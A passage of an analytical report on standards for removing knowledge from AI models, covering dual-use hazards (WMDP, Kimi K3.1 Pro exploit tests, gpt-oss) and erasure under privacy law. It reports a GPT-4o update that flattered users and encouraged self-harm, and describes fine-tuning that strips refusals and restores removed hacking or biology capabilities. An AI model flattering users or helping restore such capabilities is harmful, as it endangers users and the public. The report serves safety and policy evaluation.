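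The model's answers are now close to zero, so it would pass a non-disclosure test even with a small tolerance. Reducing its loss on the secret by 99% takes 22 steps, the same number as from a weight of zero, so it also passes a relearning test that requires it to be no faster than the reference model. But anyone who reads the weight can tell the secret from its sign, whereas a never-trained model's weight would be exactly zero. Rosati and colleagues use a similar construction to separate the information in a model's weights from the time it takes to relearn. The construction depends on exact arithmetic, since coarse rounding would erase the sign.

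Slow relearning guarantees little about disclosure either. A model that already scores above the recovery threshold has a recovery budget of zero, so a budget above zero means that the model scores below the threshold on that test. The model might still answer many of the questions. The original Llama 3.1 8B, with nothing removed, needed 93 steps to pass 60% on WMDP's biology questions at the lowest learning rate tested. It would have counted as a successful removal under a standard that required 50 steps at that rate. A relearning test also misses answers that depend on material in the user's prompt, as with the filtered Deep Ignorance models.

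### Why a never-trained model may still disclose

Retraining removes the influence of the forget set, but other documents may contain nearly the same text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and looked for 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word after seeing the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

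Many of the remaining passages had near-duplicates or shared shorter runs of words with other documents in the data. Others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter that also deleted partial matches, only about 1% of the passages remained. Most of the 40% was therefore due to a forget set that was too narrow, but some text is easy to guess. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with a different model, found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. If the warranty page in the espresso manual uses standard wording, a chatbot that never saw the manual might complete it perfectly.

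Liu and colleagues also constructed fine-tuning data that shared no long run of tokens with a target passage, yet a model trained on that data learned to reproduce the passage. Searching training data for matching passages is therefore not enough to show that a model never learned a text.

A model may be able to guess even the facts about TOFU's invented authors. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without the forgotten authors still revealed correct information about them in a considerable share of its answers, including some that seemed hard to infer. This is probably because the invented authors resemble one another, so the model can guess details about one from what it learned about the rest. A developer who treated every correct answer as evidence of failed unlearning would wrongly fail this reference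 model.

The developer could keep enlarging the forget set until the reference model stopped answering, but this may remove too much useful knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that for formulas of toxic molecules, it could mean removing all of high-school chemistry.

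## Which standard fits dual-use hazards?

Dual-use knowledge serves both helpful and harmful purposes. One of the WMDP questions that O'Brien and colleagues reprint asks which viruses can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapists need to know this, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to cause harm. Doctors who treat poisoning and people who want to poison others can use the same facts about toxic compounds. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers both start by finding a software flaw, which defenders fix and attackers write code to exploit so they can break in.

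Developers remove dual-use knowledge from a model to prevent harm. Whether the removal prevents harm depends on what people who would misuse the model could do without it.

### Marginal uplift

Misusers have other AI models, search engines, textbooks and sometimes expert help. What matters for harm is the difference that one more model makes, which is called its marginal uplift:

marginal uplift = what a misuser can do with this model and everything else available − what the same misuser can do with everything else.

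OpenAI's safety policy relies on this idea. A model reaches the policy's "High" level in biology if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

The never-trained standard instead compares the model with one trained without certain documents, and the result may have little to do with harm. A model could fail because it retains some textbook virology that anyone can look up in seconds. Another could match its reference model exactly and still be a great help to a misuser, because it reasons well about papers the misuser pastes in. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models could use such papers, point out that a misuser who can find the papers with a search tool may not need the model. That argument is convincing if the misuser needs a single fact,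 but less so if they can't understand the papers they find.

The relearning standard is closer to the mark because it measures a cost that a misuser would face. But a misuser will take the cheapest route, so

cost to the misuser = the smaller of this model's recovery budget and the cost of the best alternative.

Suppose restoring a capability to one model costs $50,000, but another downloadable model can do the same work after $5,000 of training. A misuser would pay the $5,000. Raising the cost of restoring the first model's capability to $500,000 wouldn't change what the misuser pays while the second model is available, and it will probably stay available if people can download it.

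The non-disclosure standard measures what a misuser can get by asking the model. It is enough only if asking is all the misuser can do, which depends on who holds the weights.

### Who can retrain the model and who can withdraw it

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop them using the copies they already have.

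The provider of a closed model decides whether anyone else may train it, and can also monitor requests, block accounts and repair safeguards that fail. A non-disclosure standard that covers the whole system therefore suits most closed models. If the provider sells fine-tuning, the standard should also include a relearning test.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dual-use material out of the training data, then connect the model to a database of that material for trusted users only. This would work because the model can use documents it has never seen, the same ability that weakens the protection filtering gives an open-weight model.

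The relearning standard fits open-weight models better than a non-disclosure test, which doesn't cover what someone misusing a model can do with its weights. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this difficult.

The recovery budget also has to be large enough to deter the best-equipped person who is willing to share the result. That person may be far more capable than the typical misuser. Someone who restores a capability can publish the modified weights, which everyone else can then download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

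### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI faced this problem in October 2026, while preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. Most of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final training, and to a set of security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

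Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. Moonshot counted a task as solved if, within three attempts, the model made the program run code that the model chose, with the usual protections switched on. Moonshot also tested a checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that it had trained without the removal. The table gives these results and two others that Constantin reports from the same test.

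| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Developers rarely publish a comparison like this, and it is good evidence that the removal had an effect. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the effect was small compared with Moonshot's progress since K3. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points more than K3, and the removal reversed about a sixth of that gain.

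Allowing three attempts affects the size of the gap. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the two scores would imply single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. With ten attempts, both versions would solve more than 99% of the tasks. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true figures would differ, but repeated attempts would probably still make up for some of the lost skill. Wallace and colleagues observe that hundreds of attempts may be practical for someone searching for flaws on a private machine. They would be riskier for someone trying to stay unnoticed on another person's network.

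The released model also shows how little the never-trained standard can guarantee about a hazard. Moonshot ran the two later stages of training without the data it removed, so for that forget set K3.1 Pro is its own reference model and meets the standard automatically. Yet it still solved four-fifths of the exploit tasks. Some of that ability may come from security material in K3's original pre-training, which Moonshot did not repeat. Moonshot could fairly say that it removed the security data from these two stages, but it would be false to say that it removed the hacking capability. The company did not make that claim. It said that filtering had reduced the model's offensive performance, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

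Moonshot's comparison covers the model only as released and includes no relearning test, although anyone with the weights can train the model further. Having two versions would have made such a test easy to design. Moonshot could have fine-tuned the released model on security tasks and recorded how much training it took to bring the score from 81.0% back to 90.5%. Since Moonshot left the general coding skill in place, restoring the missing 9.5 points might take little training.

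### Release by relative position

Moonshot argued that other models were more dangerous, not that 81% was a safe score. AsiaOne quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

This argument rightly considers marginal uplift, but its comparison with closed models is weak. A provider of a closed model can refuse a request or block an account, while someone who downloads K3.1 Pro faces neither obstacle. An open-weight model could therefore be less capable than every closed model and still be the best tool available to someone those providers would turn away.

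The comparison with DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, is more useful, and it helps Moonshot's case. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have beaten V4.1-Flash by about five points on the exploit test, but instead it trails by about five. On this one measure, a misuser who already had V4.1-Flash gained nothing from the release. Maier objects that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models, because it rests on Moonshot's internal test.

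The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since examined the released version. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The table gives the results reported in Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

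| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company, starting inside the network | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Better-protected version, starting outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

A successful attack took 23 steps on the first two networks, and each of K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as released, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success rates against a real company could be lower.

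These results only partly support Moonshot's claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved the hardest network in every run they completed, which puts K3.1 Pro well behind the best closed models. But K3.1 Pro was about level with Mythos 5, which is some four and a half months older. With 10 to 12 attempts each, there were too few runs to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

AISI's test also can't show what the removal achieved, because it covered only the released version and measured attacks on networks instead of exploit writing. A suitable outside test, ExploitBench, already existed. It measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench results. In that July assessment, K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, 2026,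 *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Running ExploitBench on both versions of K3.1 Pro would have checked Moonshot's main figures directly. The best time to do this was October, when the model was available only through Moonshot's own services. By the time AISI published its results in December, Moonshot had released the weights and could not take them back.

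### How large a recovery budget is enough?

The largest relearning test in *Deep Ignorance* used about $100 of computing, but O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training text might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. They add that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the harm it can do.

OpenAI assumed a much richer attacker when it decided whether to release gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is about 10,000 times the computing cost of the *Deep Ignorance* test. Such an attacker could presumably also afford the training text.

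OpenAI also fixed the attacker's resources and asked how dangerous the model could become, whereas the usual test fixes a score and measures the resources needed to reach it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that followed: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

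To find out, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and look for mistakes in laboratory protocols. It then beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of their four biology tests and scored below it on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", so it concluded that gpt-oss was too.

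On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the fine-tuned model averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with a browser. The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same malicious training. But they also did not put the filtered hazardous documents back into gpt-oss's training, and they acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores further.

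OpenAI's design sets a more useful standard than any fixed number of steps. The test should use the resources of the most capable attacker the developer is worried about, and the threshold should be the score at which serious harm becomes likely. The model's old score may not mark that point, since restoring a weak model may be harmless and a strong model may become dangerous before it regains its old score.

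The difficulty is that someone has to define the dangerous level. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. METR also notes that the study did not cover better-funded actors. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights, which would give a misuser the benefit of training they could not have afforded.

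Whatever recovery budget the standard requires, it will not stay adequate for long. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, and its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held. Once an unfiltered open model reaches the same level, a misuser can download it instead, and the first model's recovery budget no longer matters. Removal therefore delays misuse, and even a few months may be worth having if defenders use them to fix their systems.

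Developers can abuse this reasoning. If each one releases a model slightly better than the last and points out that its own contribution is small, open models can become very dangerous without any single release seeming to matter. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. K3.1 Pro would have found an absolute limit harder to meet than the test Moonshot set itself.

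### What removal costs legitimate users

A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is also less useful to people who need to know whether a flaw in their own software is serious. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations secure their software, including old, neglected systems. These users may lose the most from a removal. A large bank can probably get approved access to a closed model, but a volunteer who maintains an old program may depend on whatever is free to download. A determined attacker, meanwhile, can switch to another open model.

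In biology, the amount of harmless text lost depends on how precise the filter is. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, because they were more worried about missing hazardous documents than about losing harmless ones. They found no apparent loss of ability outside biology, but they caution that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

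Marginal uplift also affects whether a removal is worth the harm to legitimate users. If a removal makes a model much worse for vaccine researchers while misusers can get the same help elsewhere, it does more harm than good. Alongside the hazardous test, the developer should test the model on useful work in the affected field, such as finding and repairing flaws, because a general knowledge score could stay the same even if the model became much less useful to virologists or security engineers.

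### Facts and general skills

Filtering has worked best on factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can find most of them. They add that filtering does not reliably prevent propensities such as toxic language, which need no precise knowledge. After reviewing the wider evidence, Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to produce durable protection, but filtering for toxicity or for some very narrow scientific topics does not. They leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

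Writing exploits is a general skill rather than a stock of facts or a propensity. It draws on reading code, planning and correcting mistakes, all of which a model can learn from ordinary programming. Moonshot's results fit this explanation, since most of the improvement over K3 remained without the security data. The design of the test may have contributed, because the model had the source code and a hint and so needed to remember little about security. A test of remembered facts about past attacks might have shown a much larger drop in performance.

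The gpt-oss study offers similar evidence from the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and its score on harder puzzles barely changed. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, none of which is specific to security. If such weaknesses limit a model's hacking, training it to be a better general assistant will also make it a better hacker, even if the developer has removed every document about hacking.

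Biology also requires reasoning as well as facts. When OpenAI pre-trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from half as many copies, and O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove them all. But some of OpenAI's tests also require a model to work out why an experiment failed, and general scientific reasoning may help a lot with that.

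As models improve, they may also learn a fact from fewer documents or infer it from documents that a filter passed as harmless. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models will require stricter filters. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and much weaker than commercial ones, so their results are encouraging for biology but don't guarantee that filtering would work for a model the size of K3.1 Pro.

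If a skill grows out of general coding, a data filter strict enough to remove it would probably also remove much of what makes the model worth releasing. A developer who finds that such a skill remains dangerous after realistic retraining can keep the weights closed and control access. Filtering the data again is unlikely to replace those controls.

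## Which standard does privacy law call for?

Privacy law is concerned with a person's data rather than a hazard. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people require a company to erase their personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The right applies on certain grounds, such as when someone withdraws consent or the company had no lawful reason to use the data. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The company normally has a month to respond.

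Article 17 does not mention AI models. A developer can delete someone's record from a training dataset as it would from any database. Whether it must also do something about a model it has already trained depends on whether the model itself contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

### Does a model contain personal data?

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that a language model does not contain personal data. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) bases this on how models store text. A model works with fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and with numbers that record how these relate to other fragments, so it never holds the name "Mia Müller". In some contexts, for example, "ller" is more likely to follow "Mü" than "he" is, which would make *Mühe*, German for "effort". The authority regards such numbers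 as facts about language, unlike the identifiers that EU judges have counted as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or to something that person owns.

The authority knew that researchers had made models repeat training data. It replied that, under EU case law, a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. Extracting data takes expertise, and an attacker usually needs the original training data to tell a real detail from an invented one.

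On this view, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not from the model. A company that claims erasure would only have to meet a non-disclosure standard for the whole system.

The argument about fragments is too broad, because it would also apply to an ordinary letter, which a computer stores as numbers that stand for single characters, none of which relates to anyone. The relevant question is whether someone can get the information back. The authority points out that, unlike with encryption, no key restores all the training data, but a person who asks for erasure is worried about one record. The argument about effort is stronger, though it depends on the model and the person. *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's submission to Germany's federal regulator, notes that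 a question as simple as "Who is …" can get a model to output training data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, took a different view in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. Some models trained on personal data may be anonymous, but regulators have to decide this case by case. A model designed to give out people's data can never qualify as anonymous. The Board gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it.

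National regulators are supposed to take utmost account of the Board's opinion. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority explicitly abandoned its view at a court hearing on Meta's AI training. Some academics argue for treating models as personal data more broadly than the Board does. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue that all language models memorise some of their training data, so a model trained on personal data memorises some of that data and remains subject to the GDPR after training.

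### What an anonymous model has to withstand

The Board's test has two conditions. For every person whose data went into training, both of these must be insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators judge both against all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They consider what those means cost, how long they take, what other information the person using them might have, and how technology is developing. The Board gives no number for "insignificant".

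This is a worst-case standard because it applies to each person separately. A model that protects a million people isn't anonymous if anyone can get one other person's home address from it with modest effort.

The result also depends on who can use the model. The Board expects more testing of a model that is open to the public than of one that only a company's employees can use. It also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model and the possibility that it leaks.

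A model can be anonymous under this test even if it differs measurably from one never trained on the data, as long as the difference reveals nothing about an identifiable person. A model retrained from scratch without the data can still fail if other training documents contain the same facts.

The developer has to supply the evidence. The Board wants records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If a regulator can't confirm from these records that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The Board also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". A claim of anonymity may therefore need new tests when attackers develop better methods.

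### Where membership and relearning tests come in

The Board includes membership inference among the attacks that developers might test. The Hamburg authority had discounted this kind of test, reasoning that it estimates whether a model's training included certain data but doesn't show whether the model stores them.

How much a record's membership in the training data matters depends on the dataset. Learning that a developer used a celebrity's encyclopedia entry reveals nothing private. But if a hospital trains a model only on the records of its HIV patients, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis, even if the model never repeats any of the record.

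In such a case the law comes close to the never-trained standard. The developer must ensure that the model doesn't respond differently to the patient's record than to records of people who weren't in its training data. Crude unlearning can fail here, as it did in MUSE, by making the model predict the forgotten record even worse than records it was never trained on. A retrained model is the natural comparison, but the Board doesn't require one and asks only whether someone could realistically learn something about the person.

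Fine-tuning is not on the Board's list of example attacks, but the list is open-ended and the general test is broad enough to include it. When regulators consider the cost and time of an extraction, they are in effect setting a recovery budget based on who is likely to try. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for a few dollars is surely a means that somebody might use.

The choice of fine-tuning data matters even more for personal information than for hazardous knowledge. Someone who trains a model on a woman's address already has the address, so they learn nothing new when the model repeats it. Testers should therefore follow Deeb and Roger's design by fine-tuning the model on other people's records and checking whether it then reproduces hers. They should also test compressed copies of the model, since compression can restore unlearned text.

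### Can a filter answer an erasure request?

On the Hamburg view, a model's provider meets its legal obligations after training if a filter reliably keeps a person's data out of the answers. The EDPB's test makes this view harder to defend. The EDPB recognises that measures applied to outputs can make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but these measures may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting it.

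Elsewhere, the Board lists filters and techniques applied after training to "remove or suppress personal data" as safeguards that can help a company justify using personal data without consent. That does not settle whether a filter satisfies a person's right to erasure.

However, privacy can also be a reason to use filters. Pesch cites research suggesting that removing some people's data from a model can make the remaining people's data easier to extract, so a filter might protect people better in individual cases. But Pesch rejects developers' claims that removal is impossible, and says that it is usually just laborious. In guidance from 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, expects retraining where this is proportionate, and otherwise accepts filters if the developer can show that they work.

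Two complaints about ChatGPT show the limits of filters. In April 2024 a public figure complained to Austria's regulator that the chatbot kept getting their date of birth wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not block the date without blocking everything else about the complainant. In March 2025 a Norwegian man complained that ChatGPT had falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and had mixed this with true details such as his home town. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer made this claim, but the complaint argued that the false information might still be in the model.

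A false story like this probably has no forget set, because it may not appear in any training document. Retraining without the man's data might not help either, since the new model could produce a different false story. The GDPR nevertheless requires personal data to be accurate, and the Board treats inaccurate details that a model infers about someone as personal data too. For such complaints, the natural thing to test is the model's output. A company that says it has fixed the problem should show that the falsehood doesn't return when users rephrase the question or switch off web search.

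### Changes under negotiation in the EU

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that information no longer counted as personal data for a company that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if someone else did. A company running a model could then have argued that nothing in the weights was personal data for that company, and that it therefore had nothing to erase.

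The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers in a joint statement (2026) not to adopt the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the negotiating position member states agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition. Part of the idea survives in a separate article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes.

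Another amendment deals directly with removing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in an AI system although the developer doesn't need it. A developer that finds such data must remove it or, if that would take disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft, gives the example of memorised data that the developer could remove only by "re-engineering" the model. The October position also puts removal before protection.

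If this becomes law, it will allow non-disclosure in place of removal more explicitly than anything now in the GDPR. But the developer would first have to show why removal was disproportionate, and the protection would have to last. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think tank report, recommends treating the whole sequence as an obligation throughout the system's life. The fallback also fits open-weight models badly, because publishing weights from which people can extract someone's medical history arguably makes that history available to third parties.

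The October position would also state that companies may develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. That could make it harder to argue that the training was unlawful, which is one of the grounds for erasure. People would keep their existing right to object. The Austrian campaign group noyb complains in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that mentioning this right adds nothing, because it would apply anyway.

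None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only then.

### When regulators delete the whole model

The EDPB's opinion also lists what regulators can do when a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully. They can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If erasing part is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. They may act even if nobody has asked for erasure. Any order must be proportionate, so they consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether a measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider less drastic remedies, such as retraining.

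A developer in this position has a strong incentive to claim that it has removed the data. The Board considers that if the developer can show that an unlawfully trained model has since become anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the original breach should not affect its later use. The developer may still face a penalty for the training, but it can keep using the model.

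The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models, using its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. One such order, in 2021, was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, the company told users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they switched the feature on, but until April 2019 it was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. The company also combined millions of face images extracted from users' photos with public datasets to develop its face recognition technology. It promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

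The order required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the numerical descriptions of faces it had made from the photos of users who hadn't consented. The company also had to delete every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said Everalbum would have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

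This remedy depends on how a model was developed, which is not a criterion in any of the three standards. If Everalbum had applied post-hoc unlearning to its face recognition model, the wording of the order would still have covered the resulting model, even if its weights had exactly matched those of a retrained model, because it would have been developed in part with users' photos. The company could comply only by destroying the model and developing any replacement without the photos.

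Such an order needs no unlearning test, only reliable records of which data went into which model. It also removes any capability derived from the data, so the company can't profit from it. This suits cases where the unlawful data was central to the model, but it would be hard to justify if one person's record was among billions of documents used to train a general-purpose chatbot. An individual also can't demand such an order from the FTC.

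### California's definition

Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) described the Hamburg paper as part of an international debate that might divide the US and the EU. A month later, California adopted AB 1008, which contradicts the Hamburg view. Since January 2025, the state's privacy act has provided that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it.

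The definition depends on what a system can output, so it is closer to the non-disclosure standard than to the never-trained one. A company claiming erasure in California would have to show that its system can no longer produce the person's information. The act doesn't say how to delete information from a model, or whether a model that would reveal an address without its filter is still "capable" of outputting it, though a model with open weights presumably is.

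The right is narrower than the definition suggests. It covers information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the act excludes much publicly available information. So someone who typed an address into a chatbot has a stronger claim than someone whose name the developer collected from a news site.

### One person's request

Suppose a customer of the espresso firm in Germany, Lena Vogt, burned her hand when her machine's steam valve failed. The firm's customer file contains her home address and a note about the injury. She sued the firm and won, and three local newspapers named her and her town. A developer trained a chatbot on the newspaper articles and the customer file, which it had obtained without permission. Vogt asks the developer to erase her data.

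The customer file is legally straightforward. The developer had no lawful basis for using the file, so the developer deletes her record from the training data and retrains the model. The table shows what she can expect from the new version.

| Question | Source of the old answer | Answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| What is her home address? | Customer file | The model should not know |
| Did her espresso machine injure her? | Customer file and newspapers | Yes, from the newspapers |
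| Which town does she live in? | Customer file and newspapers | The right town, from the newspapers |
| Did she lose her case? | None, because the model made it up | The model may still say yes |

The new model meets the never-trained standard for the customer's record. It still contains personal data about her, so it isn't anonymous under the Board's test, and she may be surprised that it can talk about her burn. The developer can accurately tell her that it has erased her customer record, but not that it has "erased your data".

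Now suppose the developer uses post-hoc unlearning instead. Testers ask for her address in 1,000 different ways, and the model gives it correctly four times, a rate of 0.4%. If each attempt has the same independent chance, someone who asks 500 times has about an 87% chance of seeing the address at least once. The Hamburg authority might object that this person couldn't tell which answer was right. But if the wrong answers are all different, an address that appears two or three times will stand out. A stalker could easily automate this on a public chatbot, so a regulator would have good reason not to call the likelihood insignificant.

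The articles are a harder question. The newspapers can rely on the exception for freedom of expression, but it is less clear that a chatbot developer can. Vogt may object to the developer's use of the articles, and the developer must then show compelling grounds for continuing. The EU's Court of Justice set a precedent in a 2014 case against Google, when it held that a search engine may have to stop showing certain links when someone searches for a person's name, even if the newspaper can lawfully keep the article online. A filter that stops the chatbot from discussing the burn when someone asks about Vogt by name would work in much the same way. Whether she is entitled to one depends on whether her privacy outweighs the public's interest in knowing about a dangerous machine. The developer could reasonably argue that it doesn't, because her case is recent and the articles concern product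 safety.

If she wins that argument, the filter also has to cover whatever the chatbot finds through web search. Her complaint about the invented defeat in court is separate, because she can demand accuracy even if every article stays in the training data. If the developer had already published the old weights, Article 17 would require it to take reasonable steps to tell others who use them about her request, but the developer could not delete her address from their copies.

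## Which standard fits licences to release models or use data?

Two kinds of licence matter for removal claims. One permits a developer to release a model, and a government could grant or refuse it according to what the model can do. The other permits a developer to train on data or on another model's answers. If the developer never had this second licence, or it has expired, the owner may demand that the developer remove the material's influence from the model. A regulator worries about what people will do with a model after its release, while a data owner wants the developer to give up what it gained from the material.

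### Permission to release a model

Neither the EU nor the United States requires developers of general-purpose models to obtain a licence before release. The EU comes closest to a rule about removal in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers may sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, lists filtered training data as a possible safeguard and calls for safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. This is a relearning standard in outline, but the Code sets no recovery budget and no separate test for a capability that a developer says it has removed.

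Another EU threshold affects who is responsible for later changes. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Restoring a removed capability takes far less computing. Even against Glarou and Jaggi's strongest defence, it took 0.01% of the pre-training tokens. Someone who restored a dangerous capability with so little computing would not take on a provider's duties.

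The US federal government offers a voluntary review of AI models before release. President Trump ordered a framework for the review in June 2026, and officials finished the framework by the August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, but that a person familiar with the briefing said the framework does not clearly define which models count as "state-of-the-art" or as national security risks. The administration kept the text private, so outsiders could not tell whether it included a standard for capability removal.

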